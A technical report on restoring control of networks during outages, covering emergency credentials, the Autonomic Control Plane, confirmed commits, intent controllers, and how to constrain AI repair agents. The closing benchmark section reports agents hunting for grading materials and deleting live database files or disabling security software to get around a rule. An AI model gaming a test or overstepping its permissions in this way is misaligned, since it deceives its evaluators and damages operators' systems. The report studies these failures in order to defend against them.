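Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, declared the programme complete. Until then, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, and those routes reached few tools. Cloudflare audited the tools its engineers need to see, debug and change the network, and built backup authorization for 18 key services. After small exercises, it held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April. It now releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if the network's health gets worse.

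This is a large improvement on November, but Cloudflare did not say whether customers still need Turnstile to reach the dashboard, or whether the drill cut engineers off from their normal logins, which would have been the hardest and most useful test. Cloudflare did give products a safer way to fail. If a faulty bot file appeared again, the software should keep using the previous one, so the emergency routes would be less likely to be needed.

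### A way in for intruders

An intruder could also use an emergency route past the access controls. Google advises against special accounts, such as ones for senior employees, that still work after a company has cancelled everyone else's credentials. A thief who captured one could keep getting in after the cancellation. Improvised routes carry a similar risk. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around the outage, including who had approved emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

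One reply is to require two people. Suppose each key holder has a 50% chance of being available at a given moment, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and these events are all independent.

| Key holders | People needed to get in | Chance that enough are available | Chance that enough keys are stolen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 97% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 81% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.9% | 9.6% |
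| 10 | 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

Going from five people who can each act alone to ten who must act in pairs improves both availability and security. Cloudflare could therefore let more people use its emergency routes without necessarily making the routes less secure, though it has not said whether those people need a second approval.

However, the thefts may not be independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that if all the approvers use the same kind of centrally managed computer, an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into them all. For the riskiest operations, they suggest also requiring confirmation from a separate, more tightly secured phone. Approvers also have to feel free to refuse. An engineer may not want to turn down a manager standing at her desk, especially during an outage.

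Logs and alerts, the other common answer, discourage insiders and help investigators afterwards, but emergency sessions are the hardest to log well. Engineers often need unrestricted access in an emergency because nobody knows in advance which commands will be necessary. Barrett and colleagues note that recording the start of such a session doesn't show what someone did in it, and that a skilled insider can easily evade many recording tools. An alert may come too late, since a bad change can start doing damage within two minutes, as it did at Rogers.

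Microsoft has moved towards stricter security. Its guide tells customers to exempt at least one emergency account from multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, so that the account works when the authentication service is disrupted. But Microsoft now requires that second proof from everyone who signs in to its main administration sites, including people using emergency accounts, who can provide it with a hardware key or a digital certificate. A post on Microsoft's community site warns that hardware keys could cause problems in a crisis, when people may be asking where the key is and who knows its PIN. It recommends simple methods, such as a password split into parts and stored in envelopes. The envelopes are easier to use under stress, but a hardware key is much harder to steal remotely.

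Atlassian, which makes software for teams, chose to remove the circular dependencies in its platform that could block recovery, and to keep break-glass fixes to a minimum. Having fewer emergency routes gives intruders less to attack. But a company has to keep looking for new dependencies, and it needs tests as well as reviews on paper to find them. Meta (2022) built a framework called BellJar to test how the layers of its systems recover from the worst outages, yet a circular dependency still took down one of its schedulers in 2025. A company should remove the dependencies it can find and keep an emergency route for the ones it has missed.

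Whether the extra security is worth the delay depends on how long the delay is. Cloudflare did not publish that figure, and neither did Facebook when it defended its slow physical access in 2021.

### When the usual operator is an AI

Google's rules treat automation as the safer way to make changes. Czapiński and Wolafka argued that a company has to fix a mistake in automation only once, whereas new team members can repeat old mistakes. This is true of a script, but an AI agent has no single line of code to correct. An agent that runs a network may also have wider access than any one engineer, perhaps including control over the login system. Google wrote its advice on emergency credentials with human attackers in mind, but much of it also applies to a mistaken agent.

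The agent should not be able to read the emergency credentials. If it can open the password vault, it can use the emergency account, and it may copy the password into its own logs while investigating something else. Hardware keys and sealed envelopes avoid this. The agent may still need to know that the account exists. Otherwise, when looking for security risks, it could reasonably delete a powerful account that nobody has used for a year and a half.

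The agent should not be able to cancel the emergency credentials either. Companies distribute lists of cancelled credentials to their servers, and Google warns that one bad list could cancel every credential in the company. Its remedy is for each server to refuse any list that would cancel the server's own credentials. A list that cancels everything then has no effect, and an attacker can disable at most half the servers with one list. The carrier could program its routers to reject any update that removes the emergency account unless two people confirm it. This rule would apply whether the update came from an intruder, a careless engineer or an agent.

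An agent could also undo the repair. Google's software continually compares the files on each machine with a central record and reverses any change made outside the normal tools. This protects well against intruders, but the software can't distinguish an engineer's emergency fix from an intruder's change. An agent watching for attacks might likewise block a 2 a.m. login from a rarely used account followed by unreviewed commands. Opening the emergency route should therefore stop the agent from changing the affected equipment. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a central safety check that important programs consult before they change anything, and that can freeze all changes during an outage. An agent's commands should have to pass such a check, so that the freeze works even if the agent misunderstands it.

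Alerts about the emergency account have to go straight to people, over a channel that the agent doesn't manage. If an agent filters them, people may not learn that it has changed an emergency credential. Microsoft suggests sending these alerts to administrators by both email and text message. Companies have good reasons to let AI sort their other alerts. In Google's Friday outage, alarms fired so often that they overwhelmed the on-call engineers and clogged even the emergency communication channels. But alerts about the emergency account should be few enough that nobody needs to filter them.

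An agent should not count as the second approver for people's emergency access, because a mistake by the agent, or an outage that took it down, could then keep them out. An agent is also a weak check on another agent. Two copies of one model may make the same mistake, just as two identical workstations may have the same security hole. Cloudflare uses AI more cautiously in its code reviews, where the AI flags code that may break the company's engineering rules and people must then review it.

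Operators can test most of this before an emergency. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing down what each role should be able to do, then attempting both permitted and forbidden actions and comparing the results. If an AI agent runs the network, the carrier could use the agent's login on a copy of the network to try to read, change and delete the emergency account. Every attempt should fail, and a person should get a text message about each one.

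## The Autonomic Control Plane: a management path that bad configuration cannot cut

Emergency credentials are useless if the login request never reaches the router. Rogers has since built a separate management network, but many operators can't afford one. In May 2021 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a cheaper alternative. *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)*, by Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, specifies a second network that routers build automatically over the same cables that carry customers' traffic. Operators configure almost none of it, so a bad configuration can break it in only a few ways.

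The standard cites T-Mobile's US outage of June 2020 as an example of the problem. According to the regulator's report, engineers almost immediately realised that they had misdiagnosed a fault, but they could not restore the link remotely because their management tools "relied on the same paths they had just disabled".

### Self-managing networks that people can overrule

The idea comes from autonomic computing, IBM's 2001 proposal for systems that configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves. In 2010 Cisco began a project to apply it to networks. *Autonomic Networking* (Behringer, Pritikin and colleagues, 2015) sets out the goals and distinguishes "autonomic" from "automatic". A routing protocol such as OSPF is autonomic because the routers exchange information and adapt by themselves, whereas a start-up script is automatic because people wrote its steps and may have to rewrite them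 when conditions change.

Behringer and colleagues did not want to eliminate operators, central control or emergency repairs. They expected faults that the automation could not handle, some of which would need an engineer to work directly on a device. When instructions conflict, commands for a particular device override the operator's network-wide policy, which overrides the device's autonomic behaviour. An administrator can therefore always overrule the automation. Behringer and colleagues note that nuclear power plants sometimes do the opposite, trusting a well-defined algorithm over a person in rare emergencies.

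The top level of this ranking also includes controllers and other management software that send commands to particular devices, and Behringer and colleagues leave the order within that level open. An AI agent that configures routers through the usual interfaces would therefore have the same priority as an engineer trying to correct it, so the engineer would also need a way to freeze the agent's changes, such as Google's central safety check.

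Behringer and colleagues also advise against generally having autonomic functions switch themselves off in unexpected conditions, as an aircraft's autopilot does, because this would give people under stress one more surprise to deal with. The Optus outage supports this advice, but AWS's automatic failover did harm until engineers turned it off. It may be safer for a function to keep its last working settings and stop making changes, as Google's network does when it loses its controllers.

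### How the routers build it

Ordinary in-band access has a circular dependency because engineers' sessions rely on addresses, routes and filters that were set up through earlier sessions. The Autonomic Control Plane avoids this by not depending on such settings.

1. Each router holds a digital certificate from its operator, which contains the network's name and the router's permanent address on the autonomic plane. A companion protocol can issue certificates to new equipment automatically, or a person can install them.
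2. The router creates a second routing table, separate from the one for customers' traffic, and attaches its autonomic address to it. Nobody has to plan these addresses. They begin with a prefix that contains 40 bits computed from the network's name, so two companies that merge their networks have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a clash.
3. The router announces itself on every physical link, normally once a minute. It uses a link-local address, which a device generates for itself and which works only on that link.
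4. Neighbouring routers check each other's certificates and build an encrypted tunnel. If the check fails, the router tries again after 10 seconds and then at longer intervals, up to 640 seconds.
5. The routers run a separate routing protocol through the tunnels to learn how to reach one another. If a link breaks, they look for another path.

None of this appears in a router's configuration. Administrators can inspect all of it but change very little.

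The routing protocol, RPL, was originally designed for networks of small, low-power devices. It keeps routing tables small by organising the routers into a tree, usually rooted at an operations centre, but this makes some paths longer. Eckert and colleagues give the example of a company with operations centres in the United States and Europe. If the root is in the United States, traffic between a European site and the European centre crosses the Atlantic twice, at a path cost of 210 instead of 20. An engineer typing commands would notice some delay but could still work.

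### Four routers in a row

Suppose a carrier has four routers in a chain, with its operations centre connected to router 1. An automated job meant to delete a few old routes instead empties router 2's ordinary routing table. An engineer at the operations centre then tries to log in to router 4.

| Where the login request is | Ordinary in-band path | Autonomic path |
|---|---|---|
| Router 1 | Finds a route through router 2 and forwards the request | Finds a route in the separate table and sends the request through the tunnel to router 2 |
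| Router 2 | Has no route and drops the request | Decrypts the request, finds router 4 in the separate table and uses the tunnel to router 3 |
| Router 3 | Receives nothing | Passes the request through the last tunnel |
| Router 4 | Receives nothing | Answers along the same path |

Routers 3 and 4 are healthy, but the engineer can no longer reach them in-band. She can still reach all four routers over the autonomic plane, so she logs in to router 2 and restores its routes. The plane's tunnels still work because they run between link-local addresses, which don't need the ordinary routing table.

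This depends on how the manufacturer built the router. If the autonomic plane shares its link-local address with the ordinary network, removing that address through configuration would also break the tunnel. Eckert and colleagues therefore require manufacturers to block any configuration command that would remove or disable a shared address. A more complete solution is to give the autonomic plane its own hardware address on each link.

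The engineer also has to know router 2's autonomic address. The plane works without DNS, but people will want names. *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity of Network Operations* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018) suggests giving each device an extra DNS name that points only to its autonomic address. If DNS fails, as it did at Facebook, the engineer needs her own list of the addresses. They are IPv6 addresses, which are long and unpleasant to type, but they are meant to stay the same for the device's lifetime, so a printed list would need updating only when devices are added or replaced.

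### What it cannot survive

The autonomic plane shares links, hardware, power and an operating system with the routers it serves. If router 2 in a chain loses power or crashes, routers 3 and 4 disappear from the autonomic plane too, because traffic has no other route to them. In a ring, the traffic could go round the other way. The plane would therefore have helped much more in some past outages than in others.

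| Outage | What blocked the repair | Would an autonomic plane have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Tools competed for congested links | Only if routers gave its traffic priority |
| T-Mobile, 2020 | Tools needed a path that engineers had disabled | Yes, if the link stayed physically on |
| Facebook, 2021 | A command took down the backbone | Yes, if the command removed only routes; no, if it shut down the links themselves |
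| Rogers, 2022 | Core routers ran out of memory | Probably not, because it would have run on the same routers |
| Azure, July 2026 | Maintenance isolated the optical devices on both paths | No, unless another physical path remained |

These answers are untested judgements based on the published accounts. An autonomic plane helps most when the equipment works but its settings are wrong. An automated job or an AI agent can easily cause that kind of failure on many routers at once.

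The plane also depends on valid certificates. A router has to close a tunnel as soon as its neighbour's certificate expires or the operator revokes it. Eckert and colleagues recommend starting renewal before half of a certificate's lifetime has passed. As with emergency credentials, the time left has to outlast an outage. If a router loses contact with the renewal server at the halfway point, its certificate needs a total lifetime of at least 52 hours to last through a 26-hour outage like Rogers's. A one-year certificate leaves about six months to fix a problem. Operators can use shorter lifetimes more safely if they place certificate-issuing servers in several regions, so that a part of the network that is cut off can still renew its own certificates.

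A mistaken revocation would be worse than a missed renewal. A router must close the tunnel to a neighbour whose certificate has been revoked, even if that neighbour is its only route to the server that publishes revocations. This rule keeps intruders out, but one mistaken revocation list could close the tunnels that engineers would use to correct it. Google's rule that a server should refuse any list that cancels the server's own credentials would help here too.

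### Switching it off by mistake

The autonomic plane is most exposed to a very common command, setting a port to "down". On most routers, engineers use this command to stop traffic on a port, but it usually switches off the physical link as well. The tunnel on that link then fails, and the engineer may lose the session she is working in.

Eckert and colleagues recommend splitting the "down" command in two. The existing command would become "admin down", which blocks all ordinary traffic but keeps the link on for the autonomic plane. A separate "physical down" command would switch the link off, with extra checks. For example, the router could refuse the command if it arrives over the link it would disable, or ask for a second confirmation.

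Engineers sometimes have good reasons to prefer the old behaviour. When a link physically goes down, the router at the other end detects it at once and can redirect traffic, whereas "admin down" needs additional software to notify that router. Keeping an unused long-distance fibre link on also uses power, and some security teams will want an unused port to be fully off. The standard therefore includes an option that keeps the old meaning of "down", but an operator that chooses it loses much of the protection against mistakes.

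Someone could also disable the autonomic plane on a whole router. Eckert and colleagues would prefer that routers have no command for this, but they accept that some may. For critical networks, they suggest that a router could reject the command unless the operator has already revoked the router's certificate or refused to renew it, so that a careless script could not turn the plane off with one line. The standard advises all of this but does not require it, so an operator has to test what its own routers do.

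### Comparison with a physical out-of-band network

Carriers have built physically separate management networks since the late 1990s. Eckert and Behringer write that these networks are too expensive for many smaller providers and most other businesses. A common alternative is a console server, a small computer wired to the maintenance ports of the equipment at one site. Engineers reach it over a rented line, a cellular modem or a satellite link.

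| | Autonomic plane | Separate network or rented lines | Cellular or satellite link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Low if the routers already support it | High | Moderate, but for every site |
| Coverage | Every supporting router with a working link to another | Equipment that someone has wired up | Sites with a signal from another carrier or a clear view of the sky |
| Wrong routes on the main network | Survives | Survives | Survives |
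| Cut fibre | Survives if another path exists | Survives if its cable takes a different route | Survives |
| Crashed router | Fails on that router | Can still reach the maintenance port | Can still reach the maintenance port |
| Power cut at the site | Fails without backup power | Fails without backup power | Fails without backup power |

Eckert and Behringer concede that a management plane on the main network "can never fully achieve the same level of separation" as a physically separate one. But it extends automatically to each new router that supports it, while a physical network reaches a new router only if someone runs the cable. Physical networks can also fail when they are needed, as Facebook's did.

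A carrier can use both console servers and the autonomic plane. Suppose a console server with a cellular modem costs $1,500 plus $20 a month, or $2,700 over five years. (These prices are invented.) Equipping 1,000 sites would cost $2.7 million, but equipping only the 100 whose failure would cut off the most other sites would cost $270,000. The carrier could use the autonomic plane everywhere else. If router 2 in the chain had a console server, engineers could restart it after a crash and regain access to routers 3 and 4.

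### Using it, and letting agents use it

The autonomic plane would often be slow, because many routers would have to forward its encrypted traffic in software. Eckert and Behringer therefore recommend that management systems use the ordinary network by default and fall back on the autonomic plane. Large software downloads should wait for the ordinary network or run at a limited speed. But engineers could always use the autonomic plane for troubleshooting, which would also give them regular practice with it.

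Older management tools are another obstacle. The plane uses only IPv6, the newer form of internet addressing, and in 2018 Eckert and Behringer reported that many businesses still ran their management systems on IPv4. Those systems need a translator to use the plane, which adds another point of failure.

Eckert and colleagues report that a pre-standard version of the Autonomic Control Plane was "successfully deployed in operational networks", and that they based their choice of routing protocol on it. They don't name the operators there or describe an outage in which it helped. The IETF published the design as a Proposed Standard, a level that does not require proof of wide use. The text is still current, since the record kept by the standards' publisher, RFC Editor (2021), lists no later document that updates or replaces it, but that record doesn't show how many routers run the design.

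The standard was written with software agents in mind, but these were programs built into network devices, not language models. Eckert and colleagues argue that any system that changes a network needs a path that its own changes can't break. The same applies to an AI agent. If the job that emptied router 2's table had been an agent working in-band from the operations centre, it would have lost the connection it needed to undo its mistake. Over the autonomic plane, both the agent and the engineer could still have reached the router.

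The drawback is that a misbehaving agent would keep its access too. Ordinary management computers join the plane through a specially configured port on a router, and anything connected to that port can send traffic to every device on the plane without further authentication by the network. Eckert and colleagues therefore want these ports and computers in a physically secure room. Each device can still require its own login, so the agent's account should have narrow permissions. The agent should also connect through a different port from the engineers', so they can disconnect the agent without cutting themselves off.

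## Undoing a machine's change: confirmed commits, intent controllers and agents that can reverse themselves

An engineer who reaches a broken router still has to give it working settings. If her last command broke it, the router can restore its old settings without her, as long as it saved them and has a rule for restoring them. Many routers have such a rule, which works well when a person makes one change and watches the result, but less well when software approves its own changes or reverses people's repairs.

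### A change that expires

NETCONF is a standard protocol for reading and changing the settings of network devices. *RFC 6241* (Enns, 2011) describes an optional NETCONF feature called the confirmed commit, which is one form of the automatic rollback that Rogers had not set up in 2022. An engineer edits a draft of the router's settings, called the candidate configuration, which takes effect only when the engineer commits it. An ordinary commit is permanent, but after a confirmed commit the router returns to its previous settings unless a second commit confirms the change within a time limit, 600 seconds by default.

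Suppose the engineer in Alder wants to block hostile traffic at the Cedar router. She is working in-band, and her new filter accidentally blocks Alder too.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | She locks Cedar's configuration and adds the filter to the draft |
| 2:02 | She sends a confirmed commit; Cedar applies the filter and starts a ten-minute timer |
| 2:02 | The filter drops everything from Alder, and her session freezes |
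| 2:04 | She tries to log in again and fails |
| 2:12 | The timer runs out, and Cedar restores the old settings |
| 2:13 | She logs in and corrects the filter |

Nobody had to diagnose the mistake or drive to Cedar. The confirmation has to travel over the connection the change may have cut, so a change that locks out its author normally can't become permanent. *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a manual from the router maker Juniper, describes the same use.

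Cedar might have restored the old settings sooner. The router must restore them at once if the session that sent the commit ends, but a blocked session can look open to the router for several minutes. Engineers can switch this rule off by adding a token to the commit, which helps when a change will briefly interrupt the connection. The change then survives the loss of the session, and anyone with the token can confirm it from another session. A router that reboots during the wait must also restore the old settings, although a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* would let it keep waiting if the commit carried a token.

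A shorter timer shortens a lockout but leaves less time for checks. With a two-minute limit, the engineer would have regained access at 2:04. Each further confirmed commit restarts the timer with a new limit, so she could begin with two minutes, enough to check whether she still has access, and then allow an hour to watch customers' traffic.

### What a confirmation leaves unchecked

A confirmation proves only that someone could still reach the router. Customers' traffic may be going nowhere while the engineer's session works perfectly.

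Some harm also appears only after the time allowed for confirming a change. At OpenAI in 2024, cached DNS answers hid the damage for up to 20 minutes, twice as long as the default timer. Once the engineer has confirmed a change, the router no longer reverses it automatically, so she needs a saved copy of the old settings.

The automatic return can also do damage because it restores the whole earlier configuration. If the engineer had not locked Cedar's settings, a colleague could have connected a hospital to the router at 2:07, and the router would have disconnected it at 2:12. Enns therefore strongly recommends the lock, which would have made the colleague wait.

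Software can defeat the feature by confirming its own changes. A script might send the confirmation as soon as the router accepts the first commit, which tests the connection for only a fraction of a second. An AI agent could run better checks, but if it has misunderstood the task, it will probably check for the wrong result and then confirm.

The token offers a way around this. The agent could send its changes through a proxy like Google's, which would add a token that the agent never sees. The proxy would confirm a change only after an independent test of customers' traffic or an engineer's approval. If the agent, the proxy or the connection failed in the meantime, the router would go back to its old settings when the timer ran out.

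### Stating the outcome and leaving the steps to software

A confirmed commit ends when someone confirms it or the timer runs out, but in intent-based networking, software keeps correcting the network indefinitely. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), an Internet Research Task Force document, defines an intent as a set of goals and outcomes for a network, stated without the steps for achieving them. For example, "Keep the delay between Alder and Cedar under 15 milliseconds" is an intent, but an instruction to build a tunnel from Alder to Cedar through Birch is not, because it names the means. An intent can also specify which goal matters more. One of the document's examples keeps certain traffic off a particular vendor's equipment even if service gets worse.

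A controller first translates the intent into settings for individual devices. It may prompt the operator to clarify a vague intent. It then sends out the settings in a suitable order. In the next step, called assurance, it measures the network, compares the results with the intent and corrects any difference. Clemm and colleagues call a gradual departure from the intent "intent drift".

This design has an inner loop that measures and corrects the network with no person involved, and an outer loop in which people read the controller's reports and change the intent. Clemm and colleagues also want the system to alert people to problems that need their attention, keep errors from spreading and fall back to an earlier safe state. They suggest putting security rules in a "deeper" level of intent that overrides the rest and that ordinary operations can't change. An operator could put a recovery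 rule there, such as one that forbids the controller from removing engineers' emergency access.

Clemm and colleagues do not describe a way for people to pause the inner loop. An engineer who needs to change a device herself during an outage therefore works outside both loops.

### When the controller reverses the repair

Suppose the direct fibre from Alder to Cedar has a delay of 8 milliseconds and the route through Birch has a delay of 18. At 2 a.m. a failing optical part starts corrupting 5% of the packets on the direct fibre. The carrier's intent covers only delay, so the controller detects no fault. At 2:10 the engineer moves the traffic to the Birch route by hand, and the losses stop. At 2:15 the controller makes its regular check, measures a delay above the 15-millisecond limit and moves everything back. The losses return, and the engineer may well conclude that her repair failed or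 that there is a second fault.

The controller did what the carrier had asked. The engineer's repair was a lower-level management operation, which Clemm and colleagues list among the causes of drift. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial controllers from Cisco, Nokia and Juniper already compare a stored description of the network with the live devices. Operators should test how their own controllers respond to a manual change.

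The simplest remedy is to pause the control loop. One command should be enough, and the engineer doesn't have to understand why the controller keeps reversing her changes. But a paused controller also stops repairing other faults. Somebody has to remember to restart it, and to do so carefully enough to avoid a rush of delayed changes like Azure's in September 2026.

A scoped override does less harm. The engineer tells the controller to leave the traffic between Alder and Cedar alone for four hours while it continues to manage everything else. But she has to choose the scope correctly. If she protects only the settings on the Alder router, the controller may still undo her repair by changing those in Birch. The controller should also warn her before the override expires, because otherwise it could undo the repair at 6 a.m., after she has gone home.

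She could instead edit the intent, for example by adding that traffic must avoid the direct fibre until a technician replaces the part, even if the delay rises to 20 milliseconds. The controller would then maintain her repair, and the next shift could see the reason for it. This is the best long-term remedy, but the controller must be reachable and translate the new intent correctly, and she can't count on either during an outage. In an emergency, the engineer should therefore start with an override and edit the intent afterwards. She should pause the controller if she can't tell which part of the network it will change next.

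### Why rollback fails

Even when nothing reverses the engineer's work, the earlier state may be impossible to restore.

| Cause | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or overwritten state | A program replaces the only saved copy of a router's settings with the faulty ones | Keep several dated copies |
| Entangled changes | One change creates a filter, and ten later ones rely on it | Undo the latest change first |
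| Devices at different versions | Cedar has had a software upgrade and rejects commands in its old settings | Save the software version with the settings, and test the restore |
| Effects outside the network | Other companies' servers have stored a wrong DNS answer for a day | Shorten the storage time before the change |
| Snapshots under the same automation | An agent that can delete data can delete its backups too | Keep copies that the agent can't alter |

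Engineers may not know which change to reverse, as happened at Rogers in 2022. Reversing the right one can still cause problems if later changes depend on it. For example, if ten customers' connections use a filter, deleting it may cut them off or let through everything it was blocking.

A change that covers many devices can also end up on only some of them. Suppose a controller sends a confirmed commit to 50 routers, and each confirmation independently has a 99% chance of arriving in time. The chance that all 50 arrive is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In the other 39% of cases, at least one router goes back to its old settings while the rest keep the new ones. The controller has to check for this afterwards and either finish or reverse the change on every router.

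Effects outside the network are the hardest to undo. Restoring a router's settings doesn't complete an emergency call that failed while they were wrong.

### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that repairs cloud services without human help and can undo its own repairs. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third attempts repairs, and a fourth undoes the repairs that don't work. Only the repair and undo agents may change the services.

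The agents follow a rule called transactional no-regression, which relies on a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
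2. It runs its commands, at most 20 of them.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, clearing a machine for maintenance raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the change stays. In another, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Each completed transaction leaves the severity at or below its starting point, so by induction no sequence of them can end above the initial severity.

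The proof assumes that only one agent at a time may change the system, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that every transaction has a maximum length.

STRATUS saves each object's state on a stack before changing it. The undo agent works down from the top of the stack, reversing the latest change first, without judging which changes to keep. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It runs on Kubernetes, which continually reconciles the actual state with the declared one. This reconciliation gets in the way of manual repair, but it makes undo easier because the agent can declare the old state again and let Kubernetes restore it.

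The guarantee has three limits. Chen and colleagues call the states inside a transaction "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but customers would still experience a severity of 30 until the undo finished. The proof also assumes that the system stays the same while agents only read from it, but a real fault can spread during that time. Finally, the score depends on accurate monitoring. In the Google failure that began with an error in a floor plan, automation removed the monitoring probes, so a score based on alerts might have improved while switches were losing traffic.

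The undo agent's commands also have to reach the system, and OpenAI's overloaded servers would have blocked them in 2024, as they blocked the engineers' commands. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly when applications hold their own data or a change affects something outside the system.

When engineers log in to help, the undo agent could overwrite their repairs, or the repairs could make the agents' records out of date. Opening an emergency session should therefore stop the undo agent as well as the repair agent.

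### How much undo helps

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two suites of simulated cloud failures in running systems. The table shows the results for AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| System | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 | 812 seconds |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
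| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 | 223 seconds |
| Flash | 5 | 154 seconds |
| ReAct | 3 | 46 seconds |

The study's best evidence for undo is its comparison of three versions of STRATUS. Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, while retrying with undo solved seven more. Failed repairs evidently left the system harder to fix. The sample was small, at thirteen problems, but the difference is large.

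Many of the successes took several tries. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems and at least five times on more than 30%. A failed attempt in a test wastes only a few minutes, but five failures in a live network could interrupt customers' service five more times, even if the agent reverses every attempt.

STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%) on ITBench, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. Eight of these successes deserve little weight because STRATUS restarted the failing programs, and the test software no longer recognised them, so the simulated faults did not come back. A wrong setting or a broken disk would usually survive a restart.

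*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by much of the same research group, using models newer than GPT-4o and a harder suite of 90 problems. The researchers ran STRATUS alongside two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent faced the failures both in a quiet system and during short, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

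| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, with disturbances | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet | Diagnosed and repaired, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's top repair rate in the quiet system. With disturbances, though, Claude Code did much better than STRATUS using the same model. One possible explanation is that STRATUS reversed good repairs when an unrelated crash soon afterwards raised the severity score. Clark and colleagues did not test this, and STRATUS's repair rate showed no such drop with Kimi K2.5. A controller could guard against wrongly reversing repairs by measuring for longer before it decides,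 but bad repairs would then affect customers for longer.

The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier suites lacked, such as disk faults and metastable failures like those at AWS and Microsoft. In the quiet system, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 17.9% of these, compared with 63.7% of the problems from older suites. No agent identified both interacting causes of any metastable failure.

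Agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly, depending on the agent and the conditions. This helps customers but leaves engineers with a false explanation in the record, so if the failure returns, they will start by investigating the wrong cause.

### Giving a network agent fewer ways to act

Bracciale and colleagues tested whether an agent's tools affect how reliably it changes a network by giving the same model different ways to act on an emulated network of about 25 devices. In one version, the agent could enter any command. In another, it filled in a structured request for a service, and ordinary software made the changes, tested them and rolled them back if they failed.

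The task was to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. With free commands, the agent failed all six times, connecting about 85% of the network on each attempt before reaching its limit of 40 steps. With structured requests, it succeeded all six times, in three steps. When the researchers injected packet loss and cut off devices during a simpler task, the agent succeeded all four times with structured requests but never with free commands.

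These results don't show how much of the gain came from rollback. The structured version also had a better description of the task's parts, carefully engineered software and a separate channel for making changes, which the injected faults didn't affect. A middle version, which limited the agent's commands and let it restore a snapshot, succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts at the simpler task when no faults were injected, compared with 4 of 20 with unrestricted commands, but that difference is too small to mean much.

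The agents never damaged another customer's service. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this mainly to the network, which kept customers' routes strictly separate, and to the agents' tendency to give up when stuck. They also explain why their 88 runs are too few to establish safety. If no harm occurs in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Treating the runs as one sample gives an upper limit of about 3.4%, while their target for live networks is about one harmful run in 100,000. Showing that would take about 300,000 runs without harm.

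A structured interface also limits what the agent can do in an unusual emergency, because it can't request a change the designers left out. Despite this limit, *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) restricts its repair agents to seven types of action for safety. A small program enforces the restriction by checking each plan before anything runs, so safety doesn't depend on trusting the agent. People can keep a separate emergency route for cases the seven actions don't cover.

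Most tests of network agents still measure whether the agent finishes the job. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,840 agent runs on 480 configuration tasks in emulated networks. Agents built on weaker models often ignored details of the task, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected response. The agents could read settings, change them, run checks, wait and submit their work, but they had no undo command. To reverse a mistake, an agent had to work out the opposite commands. If it gave up halfway, an engineer would have to work them out instead.

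### What agents leave behind

In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the state in which agents leave a system. They gave each of 18 combinations of agent software and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a crashed database or a degraded storage cluster. Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 89.2%, and completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. xAI's Grok 4.5 in Cursor's agent averaged 84.3%, with 75.0% of attempts perfect, and Anthropic's Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 83.1%, with 72.2% perfect. Stronger models have come out since.

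Across all 18 combinations, the repaired systems passed 91.5% of the checks on whether they worked but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, which can unintentionally roll it back. The agents passed 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, though these came from only two tasks.

The researchers also used an AI model to check the agents' logs for dangerous actions. It flagged 27 of the 16,511 commands. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for the test's grading materials. The other five could have hurt a real operator, including deleting live database files, wiping a machine to make it rejoin its cluster, and switching off a security program across a seven-machine system to get around one faulty rule.

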